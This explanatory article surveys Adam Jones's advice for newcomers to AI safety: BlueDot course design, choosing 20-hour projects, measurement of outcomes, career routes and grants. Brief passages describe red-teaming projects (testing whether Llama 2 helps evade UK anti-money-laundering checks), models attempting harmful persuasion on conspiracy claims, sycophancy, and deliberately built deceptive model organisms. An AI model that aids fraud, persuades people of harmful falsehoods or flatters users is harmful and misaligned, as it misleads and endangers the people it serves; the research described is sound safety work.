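# Adam Jones's advice for newcomers to AI safety and governance

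## Adam Jones, the BlueDot courses and what a newcomer needs

Adam Jones is an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before that he led the AI alignment course at BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety. In 2024 and 2025 he wrote a lot of practical advice for people who want to enter the field but do not know where to begin. It covers how to pick a first project, what to do after a course, which careers to consider, and which problems too few people work on. Much of it came from running the course, where he reviewed applications, interviewed participants, tracked who completed what, and published the results even when they were unflattering.

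AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, by technical or other means. One part of it is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people intend. In an online comment, Jones defined alignment as getting a system to try to do what its creators intend. He distinguished this from getting it to act in the interests of humanity, since a system could serve its makers well and still not be great for the world. AI governance covers some of what alignment leaves open, through the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. When Jones sketched a new introductory course in BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI Safety courses proposal* in September 2024, he listed moral philosophy and competence (roughly, whether a system is good at what it tries to do) as further areas of AI safety.

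BlueDot Impact, founded in Cambridge in August 2022, does field-building, which means recruiting, training and supporting people so that a field has the workers it needs. It describes its method as finding able people, giving them reasons and knowledge, and then connecting them to openings. The courses take about five hours a week for two or three months because the team expects the people it most wants to already have demanding jobs.

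BlueDot Impact describes Jones as its former technical AI specialist and says he advised the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI safety. He was still publishing BlueDot's course reviews at the end of October 2024. By the summer of 2025 he had moved to Anthropic, according to BlueDot's job advert *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. In the same advert, BlueDot credited him with connecting tens of graduates to jobs and advising several participants on starting organisations. Those claims should be treated with some caution, because BlueDot was trying to fill a similar post and had every reason to make its last holder look good.

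BlueDot describes his current work as safety, though a fair part of it is infrastructure, including the systems Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs). The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, launched a public registry of servers that September, with Jones as one of its maintainers. The Model Context Protocol group now lists him as an emeritus member. His standing as an adviser to beginners rests mostly on his years at BlueDot, where he watched successive groups of them try to enter the field.

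### How the 2024 alignment course worked

People applied through a form, and the team chose mostly on the answers to three open questions, slightly favouring working professionals and disfavouring school pupils. Jones (2024) explained in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that the number of places depended on how many facilitators BlueDot could find. Those accepted joined a cohort of five to eight participants, which met weekly with a facilitator who knew the subject.

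For the March 2024 round, BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* allotted two to three hours each week to reading and written exercises, followed by a video call of an hour and fifty minutes. The first sessions dealt with what very capable AI might do to the world and with the basic arguments about safety. One later session covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Another covered scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. A third covered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal parts. The learning weeks ended with technical approaches to governance and a session on how to contribute.

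Very little of the call was lecture. In the first session, the cohort played out a scenario in which a secretive company was 24 hours from releasing an AI that could do a lot of remote work. Nobody outside the company knew except the people on the call, who had to agree on a plan. Partway through, the facilitator announced that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to use it. In the second session, each participant taught a partner about a real case of an AI system going wrong, without looking at notes, and the partner then had to explain the case to everyone else. Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that participants kept naming this kind of exercise as a favourite. When he interviewed people from the June round for BlueDot Impact, several told him that having to discuss the material had shown them they understood much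 less of it than they had thought.

In the project phase, which followed the learning weeks, each participant was to spend about 20 hours on an independent project. Nearly anything relevant to AI safety counted, including an explainer, a theoretical piece or an analysis of a governance proposal, though at least one participant spent part of the course worrying that it had to be machine-learning engineering. Projects were a late addition. BlueDot first tried them on the alignment course in early 2023, in a version that leaned towards career planning. The team then rebuilt the phase around doing research. BlueDot Impact explained in a footnote that it did so because it believed skills transfer poorly from one activity to another.

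The organisers kept changing the course format. In March 2024 they moved participants into new cohorts for the project phase so that people with similar topics could help each other. Participants found the move confusing, and several facilitators thought it was clearly a mistake. From June, participants stayed in their original cohorts. The June round also added an eighth learning session, which covered making models robust to attack, making them forget dangerous knowledge, and controlling models that might be misaligned.

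By September, Jones wanted to go further and split up the course. He thought that almost two thirds of the alignment course duplicated the governance course, that the thirteen-week commitment put off good applicants, and that some people already working in AI safety stayed away because they did not want to do a project. He proposed making the project phase a separate course, though he acknowledged that fewer people might then do a project. BlueDot Impact has since adopted this structure. Its *Technical AI Safety Project* is a separate follow-up to its *Technical AI Safety* course, and graduates of that course get priority.

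### Motivation, skills and context

In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) wrote that the course was meant to give newcomers motivation, skills and context, and judged it on each separately.

Motivation means having reasons to work on the problem, not just enthusiasm. Jones counted it as a failure of motivation when participants did not grasp how much damage a catastrophe could do, or when they misunderstood which parts of AI safety the team thought worth their effort. Motivation therefore includes beliefs as well as a feeling, and those beliefs are disputable. Some participants he interviewed complained that the course dwelt too much on near-term risks, and an equal number complained that it dwelt too much on long-term ones. This measure would also make it hard to tell a participant who understood the argument for catastrophic risk and rejected it from one who never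 understood it, a problem Jones does not discuss.

The skills Jones named were critical thinking, written communication and research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. He noted that none of these is specific to alignment and wondered whether an alignment course was the right place to teach them, but hiring managers kept telling his team that applicants lacked them.

Context means knowing which techniques exist in the field, roughly how they work and where they fail. The expected depth was that of a survey course. Jones asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most could give an accurate but vague account, but few could describe the middle step, in which a second model learns to predict people's preferences and its scores are then used to train the first.

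A newcomer can lack motivation, skills or context while having the other two, as three invented examples show. A software engineer learns every technique on the syllabus and writes clear reports, but she signed up because the subject is interesting and has never formed a view on why an advanced AI might do great harm. She lacks motivation, so when she has to choose a project, she has no reason to prefer one that bears on the danger. A student takes the danger seriously and knows the reading list, but he lacks the skills to judge which of his five ideas deserves a month's work, or to write up the one he chose so that others can follow it. A civil servant fears what AI may do and reasons and drafts well, but she lacks context, so she proposes a scheme as new when researchers tried and dropped it some years ago. Her gap is probably the quickest to fix, since participants picked up context more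 readily than anything else on the course.

The three overlap somewhat. Jones thought that clearer motivation also improves research taste, because people who know what problem they want to solve can ask whether each idea would help. He also considered admitting only people who already had the skills and spending the course on the other two, but too few applicants would have qualified, and BlueDot would have been running a very different programme.

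### What the team could measure

The aim was for more people to do more good on important problems. Jones saw two obstacles to measuring this. BlueDot would have to know what good each graduate was doing and how much of it the course had caused, and even with perfect knowledge the answer would arrive late, since many graduates need further training before they can contribute much. BlueDot did attempt a direct count once, in a follow-up of the 2022 alignment course that Jones's colleague Dewi Erwan published in May 2024. The share of participants working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%, according to the follow-up's title in BlueDot Impact's *Blog posts*. That result took two years to get, and it doesn't show how much the course contributed, because people who apply for an alignment course are often already on their way into the field.

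For the 2024 rounds, the team therefore tracked things it could see within weeks: the number of accepted participants, their ratings of the readings, attendance, how well people felt they understood the material, and the number and quality of projects. Jones counted more participants as an improvement only if admission standards stayed the same, and higher ratings only if people were still learning what the session was meant to teach.

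Each measure is flawed, and Jones supplied most of the examples himself. In June the session on mechanistic interpretability earned the highest ratings of the course but also drew the most complaints, mainly that the readings were too hard. Some participants were recorded as absent from project sessions because they preferred to meet their facilitator one to one or work alone. One participant in national security did a project that sounded interesting but could not show it to the judges. Others fell ill or had family emergencies. A couple, including some of the sort of people BlueDot most hoped to reach, dropped the project to get on with AI safety work in governments or think tanks. Jones called the measures "highly lossy proxies for impact", which seems about right.

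A further reason for caution is that the proxies gave inconsistent results in the March 2024 figures. The team had marked some applicants as a "strong yes", and facilitators later singled out 11% of these as especially promising, against 5% of everyone else, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04). But the same applicants did only slightly better on projects, where 14% submitted high-quality work against 12% of the others, and slightly worse on engagement, where 28% missed no more than one session against 30%. Neither of these gaps was statistically significant. Jones guessed that the best applicants were keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out. He may be right, but it could equally be that a facilitator's impression, a finished project and full attendance reflect different qualities, and that none of them is a good proxy for future impact.

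Jones also found that one result was partly circular. Strong participants turned out to be good writers, but the team had identified many of them by their projects, which judges scored partly on clear communication. His interviews also missed people who had dropped out, because none of those he invited replied. His figures, such as the half of June participants who submitted a project, are therefore good evidence about how people get through a course but weak evidence about what they do with it afterwards.

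### Who wrote what

Jones wrote BlueDot's list of project ideas for the alignment course. Luke Drago, who was BlueDot's governance specialist, wrote the matching list for governance. Jones also wrote the reviews of the March and June 2024 rounds and an October 2024 article on whether feedback on project proposals leads to better projects. He updated the existing careers guide and wrote the course's explainer on what alignment is. In the blog notes *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024), one participant credited the explainer with setting the terminology for the second week. The January 2025 essays are Jones's own work. They include *Alignment is not all you need*, about the problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded.

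## Choosing and finishing a first project

The 20-hour project, spread over five weeks, made some participants in the June 2024 round anxious. When Jones interviewed them for BlueDot Impact, some doubted that they would come up with a good idea. The main help available was his list of project ideas, which included eight from a contributor called Chris Leong and at least one from the researcher Alex Turner.

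### Finding an idea

In the list of project ideas that BlueDot Impact published for its participants, Jones first advised them to try to find a project without using the list. He thought looking for one was good practice in working out which problems matter. He advised anyone who did take an idea from the list to adapt it to their own skills and interests.

He also wanted people to use knowledge that most AI researchers lacked. He pointed out that there had been much less red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) in languages other than English, in less prominent disciplines, or on political questions outside the US. He thought "Red-team a model with things I know" was still too vague. As a better version, he suggested that someone with a background in financial technology test whether Llama 2, an open model from Meta, could help criminals get round the identity and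 money-laundering checks that UK banks must run.

Ivan Wiryadi's January 2026 project, which BlueDot Impact later published, fits this advice well. Wiryadi took existing detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag high-stakes conversations and tested them on Indonesian, a language absent from their training data. They still worked, with scores only about 1% lower. The larger problem, unrelated to Indonesian, was that scores fell by 6 to 13% between the artificial training data and more natural conversations.

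Another of Jones's rules was to prefer action to strategy. He gave it as a warning under one project idea, investigating whether current training methods only patch bad behaviour case by case. Jones thought AI strategy was important, and he has since written about the field's lack of a plan, but he expected newcomers to know too little to do it well. This seems right for most people with 20 hours. A small experiment gives a result even if the person running it has misjudged how much the result matters, while a strategy essay by someone who doesn't know the earlier attempts may be worth very little. But Jones did not apply the rule evenly, since in the same list he invited participants, without any such warning, to judge whether the strategy of the UK or US government's AI safety institute is roughly correct. The rule can also conflict with his advice about background, because a civil servant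 may know more about how a regulator could fail than about how to train a model.

For anyone who still has no project idea, Jones suggested "invention dice", which means picking items at random from two lists and forcing yourself to think of a project that fits them. One list has 43 topics, such as watermarking, debate between AI systems and compute governance (regulating AI through the chips it needs). The other has 11 modifiers, such as "with toy models" or "in your specific country". That makes 473 pairs, and Jones suggested drawing two topics at once for more combinations. Many pairs are useless, but "audit logging" with "in your specific country" might lead a nurse to ask which records a hospital would need to find out why an AI system gave bad advice. Choosing between the resulting ideas still takes some research taste.

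The list covers a wide range of topics. One idea concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to agree with the user. It would be useful to know whether the public prefers models that flatter them because, if so, companies competing for users would have a reason to keep the flattery in. Jones proposed that a participant fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of chosen examples) to make it more or less sycophantic, then ask members of the public which version they prefer, or which they think is more correct on political topics.

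The other idea concerns the thresholds at which regulation should start to apply to a model. A simple threshold uses one quantity, usually the number of arithmetic operations in training. A compound threshold adds up several. In Jones's example, a model earns one unit for every 10²⁵ operations, one for every 10¹⁵ bytes of text and one for every 10¹⁹ bytes of images, and the rules apply above five units:

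operations ÷ 10²⁵ + text ÷ 10¹⁵ + images ÷ 10¹⁹ > 5

A model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes of text and 10¹⁹ bytes of images would score 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the rules would cover it even though no single term reaches five. The participant would work out what makes a good formula, how a government should update it, and which technical assumptions it depends on. Jones's own numbers show why this work is needed. A text term of 10¹⁵ bytes is a million gigabytes, probably far more text than any model of the time had learned from, so in practice the first term would make up nearly all of the score.

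### Cutting the idea down to 20 hours

In *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, Jones (2024) told participants to write down one primary deliverable and then ask whether they could make it simpler. His example was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's answers and researchers check whether it ends up better than the weaker one. The first deliverable might be a working setup with one small and one large open model on a single task. Participants should consider more tasks, more models or different training methods only after that.

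Governance questions also need to be made specific. One idea in the list is to study what AI regulators could learn from data protection law, which has been one of the main ways of regulating technology companies. Jones called this "still somewhat vague" and suggested a template: what can we learn from country X's enforcement of law Y, applied to catastrophic risks from AI?

Suppose a participant fills in the template with Ireland and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. That topic is still too big, because it covers years of cases and several kinds of penalty. She could narrow it to how long five decisions against large technology companies took, from the start of the investigation to the final ruling. She would produce a table of dates and a two-page post on whether a remedy that slow would be any use against a dangerous model already on sale. She might spend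 3 hours checking that the dates are public, 7 filling in the table, 4 thinking about what it implies and 6 writing and revising. She would then have a small, checkable finding about one way data protection law could fail, though it would not show whether the law works.

The rest of Jones's guide is about finishing the project. Some earlier participants had spent most of their time planning, and he thought the better projects came from people who made a rough version and improved it. He told participants to have a minimal working version by week 10, a week before the last session, and to show it to people. He also told them to schedule at least four hours a week in their calendars and stick to one idea. He strongly discouraged major changes of direction after session 9, the second project session. If they hit an obstacle after that, he thought explaining why the problem was harder than it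 looked would still be a useful result.

Jones wanted people to run quick tests before committing. Mutalib Begmuratov's project in the January 2026 round shows why. He had planned to replicate a study of poems used to attack AI models, but the paper did not give enough detail. After talking to his mentor, he switched to reproducing part of a study by the research organisation FAR.AI on whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. He tested four open models on 100 conspiracy claims, and they attempted persuasion 85 to 100% of the time.

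Several ideas in Jones's list would fail his test of simplicity. Participants and a facilitator told Jones after the June round that 20 hours was tight for a substantial project and that some of the listed ideas would take a beginner longer. Their criticism was fair, since the list includes designing and running a public opinion survey, building an open-source tool to filter huge text datasets, and, for people with experience in chip design, designing circuits that would let regulators identify chips. Facilitators had already told Jones after the March round that the ideas were too ambitious, that this made projects overrun, and that it might have demotivated people. An estimate of hours for each idea would have helped, as would a smallest version of each project like the one he gave for weak-to-strong generalisation.

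### How many people finished

In early 2023, 17% of participants in the first alignment round with projects submitted one. (Jones dates that round to February in one review and March in another.) The share rose to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. Judges rated 42% of the March 2024 projects and 56% of the June ones as high-quality, so the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%.

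The 17% is a poor baseline, given that round's lean towards career planning. March and June make a fairer comparison, and by June the team had made a lot of changes to the project phase:

- Participants stayed in the cohort they already knew.
- They had templates for both the proposal and the final write-up.
- They set goals each week and reported back on them.
- They had to give each other feedback more explicitly.
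- They could look at good projects from the previous round.

Everyone in June got all of these changes at once, so the rise from 36% to 50% can't show which of them worked. The team had also advertised with completely new material, which may have brought in different people, and the course was a week longer. The quality figures are harder to compare because BlueDot changed how it found judges. In March it relied on its own staff, contacts and some facilitators, but in June it advertised for judges and gave applicants a trial task. If the new judges were a little more generous, that could account for some of the improvement.

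Some separate evidence supports keeping cohorts together. BlueDot's governance course made that change first, and Jones's early analysis suggested that more people continued into the project phase. One facilitator from the March alignment round also reported that the reshuffled groups were much less engaged and lost many more people. Several participants told Jones in interviews that they liked the proposal template and that filling it in had given them better ideas. This evidence is suggestive, but to separate the effects, BlueDot would have had to, for example, give the template to a random half of the cohorts.

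### The test of proposal feedback

BlueDot ran one randomised test, on feedback. The central team had time to comment properly on only about half of the June proposals, so it chose that half at random and compared the results. Jones wrote up the test for BlueDot Impact in October 2024. The draw covered proposals that arrived before 29 August. The team reviewed 41 of these and did not review the other 40. It excluded one more proposal because the participant had asked for feedback before the draw.

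The reviewers commented on each participant's planning document and added an overall note on how to narrow the project and make it more novel or useful. Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 for communication, relevance and research quality, giving research quality double weight.

| | Central feedback (41 proposals) | No central feedback (40 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
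| High-quality project | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Total score (out of 20) | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The reported quality percentages are consistent with 20 high-quality projects from 41 proposals with feedback and 24 from 40 without. On those counts, a rough 95% interval for the effect of feedback runs from 33 percentage points worse to 10 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but feedback could still have had the small benefit the team expected, or done real harm. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, BlueDot would have needed about 350 proposals in each group.

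Jones concluded that the team should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. I think that was reasonable, though more because good feedback took a lot of staff time than because of the result itself. A benefit too small to show up among 81 proposals might not have been worth that time.

The test also provides little evidence about people who work alone. Everyone in both groups had feedback from their cohort and facilitator, so it measured only the effect of a third set of comments. Someone with no cohort might gain much more from a first set.

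Jones offered three possible explanations for the result but had tested none of them. Participants may already have had enough good feedback from the people around them. The comments may have addressed the wrong problem, since they were mostly about ideas and a beginner's success depends a lot on execution, including free time and existing skills. Or early criticism may have discouraged people, who then put in less effort. This would fit the lower submission rate, but that gap amounts to about three people. There is slightly more evidence for the second explanation, because participants often got stuck on implementation and asked for more help with research engineering. If it is right, a newcomer with a passable idea should probably stop refining it and make more time for the project.

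The same figures suggest when people drop out, since most of those who never finished a project had not filed a proposal by late August. About 66 of the 81 proposals in the test became projects and 15 did not. Only half of all participants submitted a project, so at least 66 people submitted nothing, and at most 15 of them had a proposal in the test. Attendance in the March round also fell, from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session.

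### What has aged, and what BlueDot suggests now

Jones wrote the list for the models of early 2024, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3. A participant can often substitute a current model, but other ideas are more dated. One was to check a forecast that developers might run out of high-quality text around 2024, and another was to find out whether early agents such as AutoGPT lived up to their marketing. Leong suggested trying sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts inside a model, and called them "the new hot thing".

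Sycophancy has lasted better as a project topic. In the January 2026 round, Alexis Wang audited a test that presents a model with a real moral dispute from Reddit, once from each side, and counts how often it agrees with whoever is telling the story. She found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details, and that the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points when she used only the faithful rewrites. *List of lists of project ideas in AI safety* offers newer ideas, including a collection of more than 100 open problems in testing AI models, with contributions from over 20 experts.

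BlueDot Impact now offers a different starting point, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, in which participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code, and then publish a write-up. They meet an expert and about eight peers for an hour each week. Applicants should be comfortable with coding, but those who aren't can do a written project instead. Much of the coding may now take less time than it did in 2024, since BlueDot's Sam Dower tells participants to leave all of it to AI.

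BlueDot's guide for software engineers, apparently by Jones's former colleague Li-Lian Ang, takes a similar approach. BlueDot Impact gives engineers three options for a project of 20 to 40 hours:

- fix two to five open issues in a tool that safety researchers use;
- reproduce one finding from a paper and add a small variation;
- repair a paper's code so that other people can run it.

Engineers should not worry much about novelty, according to the guide, and should spend at least a full day on the write-up.

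Both of these begin with existing work, whereas Jones had asked newcomers to look for their own idea first. Starting from existing work makes the project smaller and gives the participant something to check the result against. It may also help people through the stage at which so many dropped out in 2024. A higher completion rate would be hard to interpret, though, because people who apply for a project course have already decided to do a project. Newcomers also still have to choose what to start from, and one reader of the engineers' guide objected that finding a suitable paper means reading and understanding several, which could take up much of the project's time.

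## Next steps and career paths after a course

BlueDot's careers guide for technical people is an updated version of Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. BlueDot credits Rogers-Smith as the author, "with minor updates by Adam Jones". The original sent readers who did not know the arguments for alignment work to essays by Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Richard Ngo, but BlueDot's version sends them to its alignment course instead.

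### Routes into technical work

Rogers-Smith adapted the list of routes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Research leads are useful mainly for choosing good projects, and research contributors mainly for carrying projects out quickly. Nearly all contributors do empirical work, meaning experiments on existing models. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of only one organisation that hired contributors for theory.

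| Route | What it demands | Rough test of fit |
|---|---|---|
| Research lead (empirical) | Strong research taste, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, moderate engineering; usually a PhD | Publications good enough for a top-20 machine-learning PhD: roughly one workshop paper as first author and one conference paper as third author |
| Research contributor (empirical) | Strong programming, moderate research taste and knowledge of alignment; no PhD | Reproducing a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |
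| Theorist | Extremely strong reasoning and research taste, strong knowledge of alignment; a PhD helps | Being able to get into a top PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science, given the right undergraduate preparation |
| Software engineer | Strong engineering skills already, or the ability to gain them quickly | Applying now, since some teams will teach the machine learning |

The contributor test came from the AI company DeepMind, which said it would probably interview people who passed the test and whose interests matched its own. The test for leads is less reliable because, as Rogers-Smith admitted, getting two publications before the fourth year of university takes luck. A student may fail it just because their supervisor was busy.

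A PhD is the default way to become a research lead. In April 2022, Rogers-Smith could name ten people without a PhD who were clearly worth funding as leads, but thought several of them might do much better work in five years if they got one. Students who want a PhD should find a supervisor with time for them and work on whatever interests that supervisor, even if it has nothing to do with alignment. Jones advises almost the opposite, which is to look for your own project idea first. Both can be right, since a course participant with a bad idea loses 20 hours, while a PhD applicant with one loses a year of mentoring.

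Rogers-Smith suggested that people who don't yet know which route suits them learn basic deep learning, build some models and see whether they enjoy it and are good at it. They should not give up if it goes badly at first, because people often enjoy work more as they master it. They should also ask people in the field for an honest opinion and make it easy to say no, for example by explaining that they would rather switch sooner than later. Rogers-Smith also advised considering other work, and thought it was probably better to be great at governance or a support role than mediocre at technical research.

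### The skills employers find missing

Research taste is also one of three skills that newcomers lacked, according to hiring managers who spoke to Jones's team. The other two were critical thinking and written communication. In his review of the June 2024 round, Jones said the course was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job of teaching these skills.

Jones used "critical thinking" to mean reaching reasoned judgements from the information available. The team assessed it mostly through interviews and facilitators' comments about participants. He thought the group discussions helped somewhat, but not very directly, and that deliberate practice (repeated exercises aimed at a particular weakness) could help a lot. He did not estimate how much anyone had improved.

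The team judged written communication from the finished projects. June participants got the write-up template, more specific comments and new readings on writing, and learned earlier that clear communication would count towards their score. The writing was slightly better than in March, "but not by a lot".

Projects were the main evidence for research taste too. Jones thought the proposal template had helped quite a lot, but most people had gone from "poor" to "okay", not to "good". By Rogers-Smith's standards, they are closer to contributors than to leads.

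These judgements were subjective. The project scores came at the end of the course and covered only the half of participants who submitted something, so the "poor" starting point is an impression. Research taste is also hard to score. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to see whether models share experienced researchers' preferences. It looked for pairs on which people agreed, but still estimated that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so one judge's view of a beginner's project is weak evidence.

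### Further study and small grants

In December 2024 Jones suggested areas for further study in a post on BlueDot Impact's blog, *What we didn't cover in our October 2024 AI Alignment course*. They included:

- developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure changes during training;
- agent foundations, which uses maths and philosophy to work out how powerful AI agents might behave, whatever technology they run on;
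- shard theory, which treats a trained system as a collection of influences that each take over in certain situations, with no single goal;
- cooperative AI, which looks at what happens when many AI systems interact;
- model organisms of misalignment, in which researchers deliberately build a deceptive model under safe conditions so that they can study it;
- technical moral philosophy, which looks for good goals to give an advanced system.

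Jones was unsure whether the last of these had the right name. He also mentioned training AI to imitate people, but cautioned that language models already learn by imitating text from the internet and this has not made them aligned. He did not rank the areas. Agent foundations suits a theorist, while someone who liked running experiments during the course would probably make more progress with model organisms.

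In April 2024, Jones announced a grant scheme in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* for participants and facilitators who could not otherwise afford what their project needed. Most grants were to be between £50 and £1,000. The application form usually took under 15 minutes, and the team tried to answer within two working days. BlueDot would pay for computing time, paywalled papers, research subjects or a microphone for someone making videos, but not usually for a laptop, childcare or the participant's own time. It reimbursed people only after they had spent the money, which may have deterred those with the least money.

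The scheme has since grown. BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reported 77 grants averaging about $650, mostly for computing and access to models. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* now lists 1,359 rapid grants totaling $4.3 million, with a maximum of $20,000 each. A separate grant of $20,000 to $200,000 supports people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and the 84 awards so far average about $63,000. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course or have a fixed career plan, but BlueDot cannot send money to some countries, including India and China. For people who would rather have more training, BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week fellowship in San Francisco with flights, housing and food covered. The next round starts in February 2027.

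### Publishing where policymakers can read it

Jones advised newcomers to make their work public, and BlueDot Impact ended its March 2024 course with a session on doing so. In June 2024 he wrote a post for the organisation on why it works in public. In *Policymakers don't have access to paywalled articles*, he argued that anyone who wants to influence policy should publish where officials can read the work for free.

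Jones had heard that a government's chief scientific adviser relied on Sci-Hub, a website that distributes pirated papers. A minister's office had taken on interns partly because their university logins gave access to journals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to ask academics on temporary placements to fetch articles for them, which took time. Jones said staff in several US and UK departments, the EU and the UN often had the same trouble getting access to papers.

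One objection is that officials don't need the papers, because think tanks read them and write summaries. Jones replied that this is slow, that few think tanks cover catastrophic risks from AI, and that some can't get past the paywalls either. Others had told him that officials wouldn't read research even if they could. In his experience, the most committed ones did, and many policy ideas came from blogs, preprints and Twitter threads, with more respectable citations swapped in shortly before publication.

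A journal article meets this standard if the author also posts a free copy or a summary on a preprint server, a personal website or a forum. Jones wanted that version to be in plain English, and he preferred to cite sources that readers can open.

A commenter asked how much this mattered for AI, where so many papers are free on the preprint server arXiv. Jones agreed that it was less of a problem for technical papers. He saw it more in governance, where researchers from other academic fields seemed intent on publishing in journals that policymakers couldn't read. He added that he might see it unusually often, because BlueDot attracted people early in a career change who wanted to publish their projects. He has only a handful of anecdotes, too few to show how common the problem is. But posting a free copy takes about an hour, so the advice would be worth following even if he had overstated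 the problem.

### Whether the 2022 course led to careers

The best evidence on what happens to people after a course is Dewi Erwan's follow-up of the 2022 alignment round, which came before the rounds Jones reviewed. Out of 450 applicants, 342 received an offer. Erwan's team used their application forms and CVs to estimate that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for each person online, looking at LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and also sent out a survey. It counted 123 people in nearly full-time AI safety work, an increase of 105. (Erwan gives this as 37% of the 342, but it is 36%.)

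The course did not cause all of the increase, because 85 of the 105 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least a tentative plan. Based on their survey answers, Erwan thought the course had helped them find useful jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. The team compared these plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have been in the field without the course. The end of the article gives this figure as 20, without the "most".

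So the estimate depends on a guess about what 20 people would otherwise have done. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and many people began to take AI more seriously. Graduates may also have overstated how much the course helped them, because its organisers were asking. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course, and the estimate counts none of them. The team also used applications to measure where people started in 2022, but a web search and survey to measure where they ended up in 2024. A search for signs of safety work could easily count someone who only blogs about it.

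A comparison group would have helped. The 108 applicants who received no offer were probably weaker on average, but Erwan's team could have looked up those who only just missed out. If those applicants had entered the field nearly as often as the participants, the course would deserve much less credit.

The course could still have been good value. At £440 a student, it cost about £150,000 in total. If Erwan is right that 20 people entered AI safety because of it, that is £7,500 for each of them. If the true number were ten, it would be £15,000 each, which is not a lot to add someone to a small field. The figures are less exciting for an individual applicant, because on Erwan's estimate about one in 17 of the people offered a place entered AI safety as a result of the course.

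### What AI has changed

AI models have since become good at part of what Jones was trying to teach. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and tests models on the last two.

They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model under test could only describe experiments in words. In every run, the same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported back, so a model could not win just by being a better programmer. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. If that expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

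Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

The tasks suited the models in some ways because each came with a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though a drop that size on four tasks could be chance. The best experts were also more careful about noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human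 ones.

Choosing what to work on still looks harder for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers in the same areas pursued, and the AI agents fell well short. They were better at finding the general direction than at turning it into a concrete approach. The comparison partly measures conformity, since an idea that no human group pursued might still be good.

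The contributor route has probably changed the most for newcomers. Reproducing a paper in a few hundred hours is much weaker evidence of a person's skill when they can hand the coding to an AI. Roles also overlap more, so a research engineer may now write explainers and a policy specialist may run tests on a model. Jones wanted people in his project phase to have a reason for choosing one problem over another and to explain the result clearly, and these skills have held their value better than implementation has. A PhD is harder to recommend than it was in 2022, at least to someone who mainly wants one to do better research in five years.

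### Whether to work at an AI company

In 2022, Rogers-Smith named four typical employers for empirical research, and three of them (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) were companies building the most advanced models. People who care about safety now disagree sharply about whether to work at these companies.

Jones has given some reasons for his own work at Anthropic. He worries that if many people control powerful AI, someone may use it for something like bioterrorism, and that if only a few people control it, the result could be a lasting totalitarian state. He is particularly interested in using reinforcement learning to make models good at alignment research and at preventing, detecting and responding to pandemics. These reasons explain what he hopes to achieve and are not advice to newcomers to join an AI company.

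Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued the opposite in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). He wrote that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse, and he did not expect enough regulation in time. He also wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. But he accepted that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than outsiders have.

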